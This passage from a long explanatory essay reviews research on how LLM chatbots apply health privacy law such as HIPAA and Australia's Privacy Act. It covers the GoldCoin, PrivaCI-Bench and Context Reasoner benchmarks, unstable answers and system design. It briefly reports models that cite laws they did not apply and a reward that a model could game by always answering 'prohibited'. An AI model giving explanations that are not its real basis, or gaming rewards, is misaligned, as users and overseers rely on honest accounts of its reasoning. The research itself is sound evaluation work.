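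Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, but a model can reach an answer from the general look of a case and produce a suitable citation to go with it. If a reply cites section 164.501 and explains that psychotherapy notes must be separate from the medical record, the practice manager will naturally assume that the chatbot used this rule to reach its answer, when it may not have.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts the same and changed the law to test whether a model applies the law it is asked about. In their example, prison staff read a prisoner's medical correspondence without his consent. The model is asked whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture. A model that applies the named article should find a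 violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

The researchers ran the test on seven open-weight models, using real cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court. The models nearly always named the law they were asked about, as their instructions required, but their verdicts changed with the law in only 30% to 77% of cases. That range is hard to interpret because the same verdict can be correct under both laws.

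The results were clearer for confidentiality agreements. For each of six models, the researchers chose 12 agreements where swapping one obligation for another should have changed the answer. The models changed their answers in only half to two-thirds of these cases. In the rest, at least one of the two answers must have been wrong, regardless of which clause the model cited in its explanation.

Sadhu and colleagues also replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and models changed their answer at most 22% of the time. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the surrounding text often showed what the court had decided and the name may have added nothing.

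The models were much smaller than the leading chatbots, and most tests used 30 cases per model. An unchanged verdict can also come from a model that used the law but applied it wrongly. The study is a good reason not to treat a citation as proof of how a model reached its answer, but it doesn't show how often the best current models give misleading explanations.

Researchers can also keep the law the same and change a fact. *JPO* (2026) reports a test on 500 criminal cases in which legal experts edited one decisive detail, such as the quantity of drugs. A model without special training changed its output in the legally expected direction 43% of the time. Ordinary training on legal examples raised this to 61%, and the researchers' own method raised it to 83%. They take this as evidence that the prediction depends on the written reasoning. It shows more directly that the prediction depends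 on the facts, which could be true even if the written reasons had no effect on it.

The practice manager could change her question in the same way, by supposing that the psychologist wrote her analysis in the chart instead of the notebook. The analysis would then no longer be separate from the medical record, and the patient would have a right to it. If the chatbot still answered that the patient had no right to the analysis, its explanation about separate notes could not be the real basis for its answer.

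## Tests against decided privacy cases

Most of the tests described so far used tax law, bankruptcy law or invented scenarios. A court ruling on a privacy dispute is closer to a real access decision, and it supplies a reference answer, which researchers treat as correct when they score a model. Three linked projects led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology have turned such rulings into test questions. In these tests, models were good at recognising whether the HIPAA Privacy Rule applied to a dispute, but they often missed disclosures that the Rule forbids. These misses have little effect on overall accuracy, because only 20 of the 214 HIPAA test cases involve a forbidden disclosure.

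### Turning a ruling into a question

The projects rely on contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting. A patient expects her doctor to send her test results to a specialist, but not to her employer. Researchers who use the theory describe each flow by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and conditions of transfer, such as purpose and consent.

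None of the three projects covers Australian law, but Dr Y's conversation with the sergeant is a convenient example of the method.

| Element | Dr Y's case |
|---|---|
| Sender | Dr Y, a GP |
| Recipient | A police sergeant |
| Subject | Mr Z, her patient |
| Information | Her opinion that he was possibly psychotic |
| Purpose | To answer the sergeant's question |
| Consent | None |
| Does the law apply? | Yes |
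| Does the law allow the flow? | No |

The model would receive a short account of the call and would have to answer the last two questions.

Fan, Li and colleagues built the first of the three tests in *GOLDCOIN* (2024). They searched the Caselaw Access Project, Harvard's digital collection of US rulings, for the phrase "HIPAA Privacy Rule". GPT-4 then extracted the elements of the flow from each ruling, listed the HIPAA provisions involved, and classified each provision as permitting or forbidding the flow. A case under HIPAA was labeled "permit" if at least one provision permitted the flow and none forbade it, and "forbid" otherwise. Finally, GPT-4 retold the facts as a story of 200 to 500 words, without the provisions or the court's decision.

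Two people who had studied privacy law for over a year checked the results. They removed cases that didn't involve a transfer of information, deleted any leftover court analysis from the stories, and corrected the labels. This left 107 HIPAA cases. The researchers then added 107 privacy cases that HIPAA does not cover.

### Training on invented cases

Since 107 cases are too few for both training and testing, Fan and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate training cases from the text of the Privacy Rule. They split the Rule into 691 provisions and selected the 269 that permit a flow of information and the 40 that forbid one. GPT-4 generated several cases for each, and software discarded those that lacked an element of the flow or didn't match the provision. The final set had one case per provision, and two experts judged 99% of the labels correct.

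These stories are probably easier than real disputes. In one, a clinic sends a patient's records to a drug company "in exchange for financial remuneration". The provision on selling health information also uses the word "remuneration", so a model could match the story to the provision without much legal reasoning.

The researchers tested two tasks separately. The applicability task was to determine whether HIPAA covered a case. GPT-4 got 97% right with a simple prompt. Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, got 91% right before training on the invented cases and 99.5% (213 of 214) afterwards.

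That near-perfect score may partly reflect writing style. The one inapplicable case the researchers print, about a woman who accused the US tax authority of disclosing her tax return, reads like a court opinion and cites the tax code, whereas the HIPAA cases are GPT-4's retellings. If the example is typical, a model could separate the two groups without determining who must comply with HIPAA. A case about a gym that holds a customer's blood pressure readings would be a much better test of whether a model can do that.

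The compliance task used only the 107 HIPAA cases, and the model had to classify the flow in each as permitted or forbidden under the Rule. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages Fan and colleagues report.

| Model | Permitted flows it allowed (of 87) | Forbidden flows it caught (of 20) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "permit" | 87 | 0 | 81% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 75 | 9 | 79% |
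| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 65 | 15 | 75% |
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 52 | 8 | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recite the Rule | 31 | 15 | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on the invented cases | 80 | 5 | 79% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on one-word answers | 38 | 19 | 53% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on the invented cases | 68 | 13 | 76% |

No model in the study was as accurate as a program that always answered "permit" would have been.

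Training a model to recite the Privacy Rule could make it worse at applying the Rule. It cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 56% to 43% and MPT-7B's from 47% to 39%, while two other models improved by about three points. No model did better with this training than with training on the invented cases with only "permit" or "forbid" as the answer, a training method the researchers call "Direct Prompt". Learning a provision's wording evidently doesn't teach a model which facts fall under it. A vendor's claim to have trained its chatbot on HIPAA is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot can apply it.

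After training on the invented cases, Llama 2 13B gave the right verdict in 82 of the 107 cases but identified the right provision in only 57. At least 25 of its correct verdicts therefore had the wrong legal basis.

### Why each verdict needs its own score

Training on the invented cases raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 23 points, but the number of forbidden flows it caught fell from eight to five. The trained model answered "permit" much more often, which was usually correct in this set. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would choose the trained version and get more wrongful disclosures. The Mistral model trained on one-word answers caught 19 of the 20 forbidden flows, but it would have refused 49 of the 87 lawful ones.

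Fan and colleagues also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts so that the 20 forbidden cases count as much as the 87 permitted ones. GPT-4 with the step-by-step prompt scored highest, at 68 out of 100, while always answering "permit" would score 45. Macro-F1 is fairer than accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a model tends to release too much or too little.

Separate error rates are also more useful to a records office whose requests differ from the test cases. Suppose an office receives 1,000 requests, of which the law forbids 20. At the error rates GPT-4 had with the simple prompt, the office would wrongly release 11 records and wrongly refuse about 135. Its accuracy would be 85%, compared with 98% for approving every request. The rates might well differ for ordinary requests, but the office could at least see the risk of each kind of error.

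Cases where HIPAA does not apply need their own score because mistakes about whether it applies have different consequences. If a chatbot wrongly treats a clinic as outside HIPAA, the clinic may ignore all of the Privacy Rule's conditions. If it wrongly applies HIPAA to a gym, the gym may overlook the state law that governs the request.

Cases to which HIPAA doesn't apply can also inflate the overall score if they are easy to recognise. A model that identified all 107 of these cases and labelled every other case as permitted would score 91% on the full set of 214 while missing every forbidden disclosure.

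### A larger test with mixed sources

*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines the 214 GoldCoin cases with material on other laws, making about 6,400 cases in total. The task is to determine whether a law permits a flow of information, prohibits it or doesn't apply. The table shows the results for two of the six models with a simple prompt, alongside the score for always giving the most common answer.

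| Law | Source of the cases | Most common answer | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 214 cases from GoldCoin | 50% | 81% | 89% |
| GDPR | 2,462 real violations; 675 permitted examples from privacy policies and invented scenarios | 78% | 92% | 91% |
| EU AI Act | 3,000 invented scenarios | 34% | 74% | 73% |
| Various US laws | About 70 cases from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) | 84% | 70% | 65% |

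Only about 3% of the cases involve HIPAA, so a combined score would reveal little about health records.

The GDPR results are hard to interpret because the prohibited cases come from enforcement decisions and the permitted ones from company privacy policies. A model could do well by telling the two kinds of document apart, without understanding the GDPR. Nearly all the ACLU cases are violations, so always answering "prohibited" would score higher than every model tested.

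Asking a model to plan its analysis before answering had mixed effects. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HIPAA rose from 78% to 86%, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the GDPR fell from 91% to 48%. The drop may reflect truncated answers rather than worse legal reasoning, because the researchers limited replies to 512 tokens and counted any reply without a readable verdict as wrong.

Retrieval improved accuracy on HIPAA cases, raising Llama 3.1 8B to 88%, but lowered it on GDPR cases for all three models tested with retrieval. Accuracy improved consistently when Li and colleagues instead supplied the applicable provisions and a correct breakdown of the information flow. This suggests that the models could often use the right law but that retrieval didn't reliably find it.

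The researchers also wrote 147,840 multiple-choice questions to test whether models understood the flows. A question might ask who sent the information and offer four possible senders. The wrong options were far from the right one in meaning in the easy version and close to it in the hard version. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 97% of the easy HIPAA questions and 76% of the hard ones. Some of the hard questions may have had more than one defensible answer, since GPT-4o extracted the answers from the cases and similar terms can describe the same person.

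A model can correctly identify a doctor, a sergeant and a missing consent form but still fail to determine whether an exception for the police applies.

### Rewarding the right verdict

In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) used the PrivaCI-Bench cases on HIPAA, the GDPR and the AI Act to train a model, keeping a fifth of the cases for testing. They started with OpenThinker-7B, a small model that other researchers had made by giving Qwen2.5-7B extra training in reasoning. The new training had two stages:

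1. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote out its reasoning on the training cases. Software checked the answers, and OpenThinker-7B learned to imitate 5,080 of those that passed.
2. The model then produced its own answers. Software gave each one a reward of 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if it was not, and adjusted the model to make rewarded answers more likely.

Average accuracy across the three laws rose to 88.3%, 17.6 points above Qwen2.5-7B. About 9 of those points came from the reasoning training that OpenThinker-7B already had, 7.7 from imitating DeepSeek-R1, and 0.9 from the rewards. The rewards raised scores more for models that had skipped the first stage, adding 20 points to Qwen2.5-7B's score on the AI Act.

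The improvement on HIPAA comes from very few cases. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 43 cases, of which OpenThinker-7B got 35 right initially, 37 after the first stage and 38 after the second.

The training also improved the model's performance on other tasks. It scored 9 points higher than OpenThinker-7B on LegalBench, a broad collection of legal tests, and 2 points higher on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. On multiple-choice questions about information flows, it scored 75%, compared with 61% for OpenThinker-7B and 72% for Qwen2.5-7B.

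The reward has two weaknesses for access decisions. It depends only on the verdict, so a correct verdict based on a guess or the wrong provision gets the same reward as one based on sound analysis. It also treats a wrongful disclosure and a wrongful refusal as equally bad. Since 78% of the GDPR cases are violations, a model could get most of the GDPR rewards by learning to always answer "prohibited".

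The model may have learned patterns specific to this dataset. In Li and colleagues' later ContextLens tests, it scored 92% on the GDPR cases, while the far larger GPT-5 scored 88%. The small model seems unlikely to be better at interpreting the GDPR in general.

In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) argue that the focus on courtroom cases in earlier work, including *Context Reasoner*, makes it harder for models to handle other situations. Their new test has equal numbers of permitted and prohibited scenarios about the use of AI systems, and they report that leading models struggled with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote these scenarios, so some of their labels may be wrong.

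### Results from 2026

Newer models still miss violations. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on the 214 HIPAA cases. The most accurate, GPT-5.4-mini, got 88% right but labelled 11 of the 20 forbidden flows as permitted. GPT-4 with a simple prompt also missed 11 in 2024, although it chose between only two answers instead of three. With just 20 forbidden cases, a single verdict changes the share missed by five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

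The small number of HIPAA cases also discourages researchers from using them. *DAIS* (2026), a study of how to train models on intermediate reasoning steps, used the GDPR and AI Act cases from PrivaCI-Bench but left out the HIPAA cases because there were so few. Progress on health-records law could easily go unmeasured while scores on the other laws rise.

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) made the test more demanding in *Code-as-Auditor* by scoring how well systems identified which articles of a law someone had violated. Their system turns each article into computer code and a checklist of factual questions. It beat competing methods by 3.1 to 12.3 F1 points on the GDPR, the AI Act and South Korea's privacy law.

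An LLM that gives a single verdict on compliance can miss a delay, as happened in one Korean case. An agency gave facial images to outside companies in June 2020 but did not publish the details until October 2021. The LLM concluded that the agency had complied because the details had been published. But the law required people to be able to find this information at any time, so the 16-month gap was a violation. HIPAA also has time limits, which a model could overlook if it checks only whether something happened.

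### What a decided case leaves out

Court cases are a poor sample of the requests that reach a records office. Most requests are routine, such as a specialist asking for a referral letter or a patient asking for test results, and nobody sues over them. Disputes that reach a published ruling tend to be unusual or legally borderline. A model might therefore do better on everyday requests than on these tests, but the tests can't establish that. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) describes a move towards testing what AI agents do with private information during a task. Such tests would also show whether a model notices a legal problem that nobody has mentioned.

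The rulings are public, so they may be in a model's training data. The GoldCoin stories keep some of the real names. One is about Richard Moss, who was injured by another driver, Jennifer Amira, in 1997, and those names could lead a model to reproduce the decision without applying the law. Li and colleagues point out that their invented AI Act scenarios are unlikely to be in the training data. Models scored lower on those scenarios, but the scenarios were also harder to follow. Researchers could reduce the problem by using rulings issued after a model's training data ended, or by changing the fact that decided a case, as legal experts did in the test on criminal cases.

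The story may also contain hints of the outcome. In the Moss case, Amira's lawyer wrote to Moss's surgeon before the trial and summarised the medical opinions the lawyer expected to come up. According to the story, Moss had not consented and the letter "led to a significant legal contention". A model could reasonably guess "forbid" from these details alone.

The label in that case is also questionable. GoldCoin lists the lawyer as the sender and the surgeon as the recipient, but a lawyer for the other driver is not normally a covered entity. HIPAA would more naturally govern what the surgeon told the lawyer.

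The printed example of a permitted flow has a similar flaw. A county investigator suspected that someone was financially abusing an 88-year-old woman with dementia, and reported his concerns about her health to a court. The label relies on a provision that lets covered entities report abuse to the authorities. But the sender is the investigator, who is probably not a covered entity, and the story doesn't include whether her doctor disclosed anything to him. A model that answered "not applicable" might be right on the facts given, but the test would mark it wrong.

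Two examples can't show how common such problems are. Three of the PrivaCI-Bench researchers checked a sample of 30 HIPAA cases and agreed with every label, but they may not have been looking for this kind of error.

Even an accurate label leaves out much of what a court decided. "Permit" covers both disclosures the holder may make and those it must make. An order for a hospital to release part of a file doesn't fit either label. Courts also dismiss claims without deciding whether the disclosure was lawful, for example because HIPAA gives patients no right to sue.

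A label can also become outdated. The Caselaw Access Project material that GoldCoin used ends in 2020, and each court applied the law in force at the time. Dr Y's case would have the same weakness if used as a test item. "Forbid" would probably still be the right verdict, but a model could reach it by applying the old requirement that a threat be imminent and receive full marks.

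## Vague legal standards and answers that change

A GP in Brisbane has a patient who has fallen out with his brother over their father's house. At the end of an appointment, the patient tells her he would like to put his brother "in hospital", then laughs. He has been drinking heavily, but as far as she knows he has never hit anyone. She asks a chatbot whether she may warn the brother and the answer is yes, but when she asks again that evening it is no.

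The threat exception in Australia's Privacy Act might permit someone to disclose personal information in a warning if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat. But the Act's current text doesn't settle whether a particular threat is serious.

### What the text leaves open

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit as an example of a rule. A grocery store's duty to clean up a spill within a reasonable time is a standard, because what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. In health-records law, HHS's new 15-day limit for answering patients is a rule, while "serious threat", "reasonably believes" and "minimum necessary" are standards.

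Official guidance can make a standard less vague. The GP can learn from the OAIC's guidance that the threat need not be imminent, but not how much danger is enough.

Past decisions show how regulators and courts have applied the words. Dr Y lost partly because she had barely questioned the police. The Brisbane GP heard the threat herself, which puts her in a stronger position, but the decision suggests she should ask more questions before relying on the exception.

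The exception exists to prevent harm, so it could cover a warning to the brother, who can stay away, but hardly a call to the patient's employer. That purpose gives her little reason to tell the brother about the drinking.

The rest depends on facts she doesn't have yet. She could ask the patient whether he has a plan, whether he owns a weapon, and whether he would agree to her phoning his brother.

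Lawyers treat "minimum necessary" in much the same way. Suppose an American insurer asks for a patient's file to check a bill for a broken wrist. The X-ray report is clearly necessary and her psychiatric history clearly isn't. Notes on an earlier fracture of the same wrist may or may not be necessary, depending on what the insurer is trying to find out.

### Why the two answers might differ

The GP's two answers could reflect a real disagreement about the law. Two careful lawyers with all the facts might disagree about whether the threat is serious, and a chatbot's "yes" and "no" might each match one lawyer's view. *Caveat Lector* (2024) notes more generally that where the law allows several approaches, some or all of the differing answers may be viable.

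The difference could also be random. If she pasted exactly the same text both times, neither the law nor the facts changed between the two answers.

The answer may also change because the person asking has changed the wording. "Can I warn his brother?" and "Would I be breaching his privacy if I told his brother?" ask for the same legal conclusion, but only the second uses the word "breaching", which may affect the model's answer.

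Only the last two causes are instability, meaning that the answer changes while the legal substance of the question stays the same. She can't tell from two answers which cause is responsible. Researchers separate the causes by repeating identical questions, rewording questions while keeping the facts fixed, and comparing the models' answers with people's.

### The same question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models' answers to hard cases vary randomly. They used 500 decisions of US federal appeal courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that models would be less likely to recognise the case. The researchers then asked each of three models 20 times which side should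 win each case.

A model's "temperature" controls how randomly it picks each word. The temperature was set to zero, which should make the model give the same answer every time, but its answers still varied.

| Model | Questions on which the verdict changed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 (11%) | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43%) | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 (50%) | 46% |

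The companies don't publish enough about their systems to establish why the answers change. One possibility is that different servers add long lists of decimals in different orders, which produces tiny rounding differences. If two words are almost equally probable, such a difference could change which one the software picks, and that word would affect the rest of the answer.

A question counted as unstable even if only one of the 20 answers differed, so GPT-4o's 43% does not mean that it answered 43% of the questions at random. Judges had also disagreed on these cases. A more routine question, such as whether a GP can send a referral letter to a specialist, would presumably get a much steadier answer. However, users of ordinary chatbots usually can't set the temperature to zero, so the answers they get may vary more.

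A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. In one case, all three models gave contradictory answers on whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. That test closely resembles the "minimum necessary" standard in health-records law.

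Random variation can be harmful even when each answer it produces is legally respectable. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench, even though a decision for either parent might have been defensible. The GP has a similar problem if she acts on whichever answer she happens to get, because the Act requires her to have a reasonable belief of her own.

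These models date from 2024. The researchers also tested o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, on 50 of the questions. With its temperature fixed at 1, its verdict changed on 14 of them (28%). All 500 questions are public, so the test would be easy to repeat on current models.

### The same question in other words

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how the wording of a question affects a model's answer, using 138 short insurance scenarios. In each, someone suffers a loss and the model has to decide whether an ordinary English speaker would understand the policy to cover it. The researchers worded the question nine ways for each scenario. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the model agreed that the person was covered, and some added a negative.

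The study tested 15 models. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict in all nine wordings. Three models gave the same verdict on every scenario when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so they can hardly have been responding to the facts. GPT-4 did best, but it gave the same verdict in at least eight of the nine wordings for only 68 of the 138 scenarios.

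The problem is less severe than these results suggest. One version of the question asks whether the model disagrees with the statement that John is *not* covered, which would confuse many people, and the people in the comparison study answered only a plain version. But when the researchers left out the four most troublesome wordings, the other five still produced unanimous verdicts only a third of the time. Most of the models were also small, and many had little or no training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose them to test the claim that training on huge amounts of text is enough to teach a model what words ordinarily mean.

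Newer models' answers change less when a question is reworded. In a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was relatively robust to such changes. According to Purushothama and colleagues, however, its answers still did not correlate well with people's.

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Jonathan Choi had Claude 3.5 paraphrase each of five contract disputes 2,000 times. Arbel and Hoffman had used the same disputes in *Generative Interpretation* (2024) to show what models could do. Purushothama and colleagues report that Choi found considerable sensitivity to wording across models and methods, but they also point out that some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation may come from changes in meaning.

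Choi reported the spread of the models' probabilities, which doesn't show how often the verdict changed. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, calculated that rate from Choi's figures for GPT-4.1. The verdict changed in at most 3% of the rewordings in two of the five disputes, in 2% to 9% in a third dispute, and in roughly 30% to 50% in the other two.

Arbel and Hoffman have an interest in the result because Choi was criticising their method. But if their calculation is right, the effect of rewording ranges from very small to large, depending on the question. The GP could check how much it affects her own question by asking it in several ways. If the answers differ, she shouldn't rely on any one of them, though she still won't know which is right.

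### How people compare

Arbel and Hoffman argue that critics should ask "compared to what". In one part of Choi's study, people and models judged whether ordinary words fit odd cases, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer, while the three models' answers were 20 to 24 points from it. They conclude that the models vary less than people do.

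The comparison doesn't quite support that. It shows that a model's answers are about as far from the crowd's as a typical person's are, with one of the three models slightly further. It doesn't show how often a person would change their answer if someone reworded the question. Two lawyers disagreeing is also different from one lawyer giving the same client two answers on the same day.

People are also inconsistent with themselves, although that is harder to measure. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study in which parole boards granted fewer requests as a session went on and more after a meal break. They also cite a later study that attributes much of this pattern to the order of the cases.

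In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and Arbel and Hoffman describe the model as more formalist than the judges.

An updated version, *Judge AI* (2026), added newer models. They almost always upheld the decision when precedent favoured doing so, but their answers varied more when precedent required overturning it. The models may have learned to expect appeals to fail, because most real ones do. If so, a model could look very consistent on typical cases but be unreliable on unusual ones, where users most need help.

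### Twenty-six models and one word

The word "reasonable" is closer to the GP's problem. Patel and colleagues studied it by asking 26 models and 500 people for a number in 25 situations, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take. About half of the people gave a reasonable number and the others gave an ideal one. Each model gave a reasonable number 20 times for each question.

The models' answers usually fell within the range of human answers but varied less. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, most models answered 24 hours nearly every time, while people gave a range of answers. Patel and colleagues suggest that models sometimes treat a standard as a fixed rule.

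The models also leaned towards governments and companies.

| Reasonable amount | People (median) | Models (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

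Some of these gaps may reflect legal knowledge rather than bias. US immigration law normally allows 90 days to remove someone after a final order, so the models may have reproduced that figure. A lawyer might prefer their answer to the public's. But a model that answers a question of judgment with a number from a rule could also interpret "serious threat" by applying a stricter test from another law.

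The questions gave almost no context, and the researchers told the models not to explain their reasoning. None of the questions was about releasing records. The closest was about what share of the available medical details a patient wants to hear. The models' answers to it were no higher or lower than people's overall, but they varied less. The study therefore can't show whether chatbots would favour the police in a dispute over a health record, though the lean towards government is a reason to test this.

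### Can a chatbot be evidence of what words mean?

US judges often read a legal text as an ordinary English speaker would. They have traditionally used dictionaries and their own sense of the language, and some now propose using chatbots as well.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked chatbots for the word's ordinary meaning. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked them about "physically restrained", in a case about whether threatening someone with a gun restrains them. He argued in separate opinions that LLMs can predict how ordinary people use words because they train on text ranging from novels to comment threads. In the second opinion, he presented LLMs as an addition to dictionaries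 and other traditional tools.

Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports Newsom's view that judges shouldn't ask ChatGPT "for the answer to the question presented in the case".

Earlier that year, Arbel and Hoffman had argued more broadly that models could estimate what a contract's words meant in context, measure how ambiguous they were, and fill gaps. They used the actual contracts from well-known disputes. Courts have long had to choose between reading only the text, which is cheap, and hearing extensive evidence about what the parties wanted, which may be more accurate. Arbel and Hoffman think models offer a compromise between the two.

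Waldon, Schneider and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* that treating a model as an authority on ordinary meaning rests on "fundamental myths about how these tools work" (quoted in Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, *Generative Misinterpretation*, 2026). When someone asks a model what "landscaping" means, it probably imitates what people have written *about* the word, in dictionaries and online discussions. It doesn't look up and count the millions of uses of the word in its training data.

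Supporters can reply that the method doesn't matter if the answers match what people think. Eric Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions from decided US cases, and concluded that models can track public consensus at least as well as the courts. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models reproduced the direction of people's legal intuitions, though often not their strength. Purushothama and colleagues got a result similar to Martínez's, with GPT-4's probabilities predicting the majority view in up to 83% of their scenarios, but they concluded that a judge shouldn't trust a tool that errs about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning when it does.

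The critics also doubt that anyone can check such answers. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that legal meaning has no accessible "ground truth" to check them against. They compare the method to surveying breakfast-cereal consumers about the temperature of the sun. Such a survey could be large and perfectly repeatable and still not measure the temperature.

In a 2026 study, Arbel and Hoffman took a real contract, hid a clause the parties had negotiated, described a dispute that would trigger it, and asked readers to choose the missing clause from four options. Laypeople were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and LLMs 88%. On 119 other recent contracts, the LLMs were right 87% of the time.

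Part of that success came from general information about what contracts usually contain. Hoffman reports in *Contract MadLibs* that the models were still 68% accurate without the contract text. Their accuracy fell to 60% when the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, which suggests that the models were also using the text.

This is good evidence about contracts, but it doesn't carry over easily to "serious threat". A hidden clause has a right answer because the parties wrote one, whereas the legislators who wrote "serious threat" never specified a precise level of danger. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the related objection that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a term assumes there is one correct answer. Where reasonable people disagree, a single confident reply hides the disagreement.

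The third dispute is over repeatability. Waldon and colleagues reversed the models' answers by making small changes to Newsom's two questions. They warn that users can easily get a model to confirm what they already believe, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

Arbel and Hoffman accept that this is a real problem, but think the court process can control it. One side would disclose the model, version, prompt and settings it used, the other would run its own query, and the judge would weigh both. This is reasonable for a lawsuit, but it doesn't help much in a clinic, where the GP asks alone and without the patient's knowledge. Nobody is there to object if the GP is worried about the brother and rewords her question until the answer is yes.

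The argument over ordinary meaning also covers only part of her problem. Newsom wanted to know what a word includes, but she already knows what "serious" means in English and needs to decide whether this man is dangerous enough for the exception to apply. A chatbot could help by setting out the arguments on each side and listing what she should ask him. Waldon and colleagues propose something similar for judges, in which the model supports the user's thinking without anyone having to assume its judgment is good.

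### Confidence scores and majority votes

When a chatbot's answers change, it can be useful to ask how sure it is, or to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, but neither method shows that the answer is correct.

Confidence figures depend heavily on the measure used. Choi used two, one based on the probabilities of the model's words and one on the confidence it stated. For one of the five disputes, Arbel and Hoffman calculate that the verdict would change in at least 28% of rewordings under the first measure, but in at most 3.5% under the second. A user who saw only the stated confidence would think the answer was settled.

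A model can also strongly favour an answer that most people reject. In one of the insurance scenarios, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 overwhelmingly favoured "covered", an answer that only 17% of people gave.

Users also can't count on a model to recognise when a text is open to argument. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the disputed text in eight federal appeal cases was ambiguous, and the model disagreed with the court in four. This is limited evidence because the sample is small and the model is old, but a model that wrongly treats a standard as clear is unlikely to warn the user that it is open to argument.

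Taking a majority vote of repeated answers removes some random variation. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly each time, independently of its other answers. The majority of five answers would then be right about 84% of the time. But if the model has only a 30% chance, voting would reduce its accuracy to about 16%.

Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, pairs of models agreed 70% to 79% of the time, although each model agreed with the courts only about half the time. This may be because the summaries accidentally favoured one side, or because similar training led the models to similar answers. In the contract study, all six models missed the same five contracts, all of which departed from the usual terms. Hoffman warns against treating a panel of models as independent verification.

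A stable answer can be wrong for the same reasons. Claude 3.5 gave the same verdict all 20 times on 447 of the 500 appeal cases, but the published figures imply that it matched the court on at most 59% of those. Its consistency wasn't a sign that it would agree with the court. A mismatch doesn't prove that Claude was wrong, though, because the judges had disagreed about these cases.

Several chatbots could make the same error in the Brisbane GP's case by applying the old requirement that a threat be imminent, which HIPAA still has. Each might tell her, every time she asked, that she can't warn the brother because the danger isn't imminent.

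## Letting the model decide, or having it work under fixed rules

If a hospital wants the same request to get the same answer every time, it can have ordinary software make access decisions under fixed rules. It can still use an LLM, but it has to choose how much of the decision to give the model. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant built into the record system to summarise a patient's mental health assessment. The hospital could build the system in three ways.

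| Design | What the model does | What happens to the nurse's request |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | Judges every request | The model reads the request and the assessment, then answers or refuses |
| The model drafts | Writes rules or labels in advance | Software refuses, because the model earlier labelled the assessment "doctors only" |
| People set the rules | Works only with records the requester may see | Software refuses, because the privacy officer chose that label, and the model never receives the assessment |

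The evidence favours the third design for routine staff requests, although no study compares all three on real health records. Fixed rules help less with a call from the police or a threat against a relative, because someone still has to judge whether the legal conditions are met.

### A rule with two conditions

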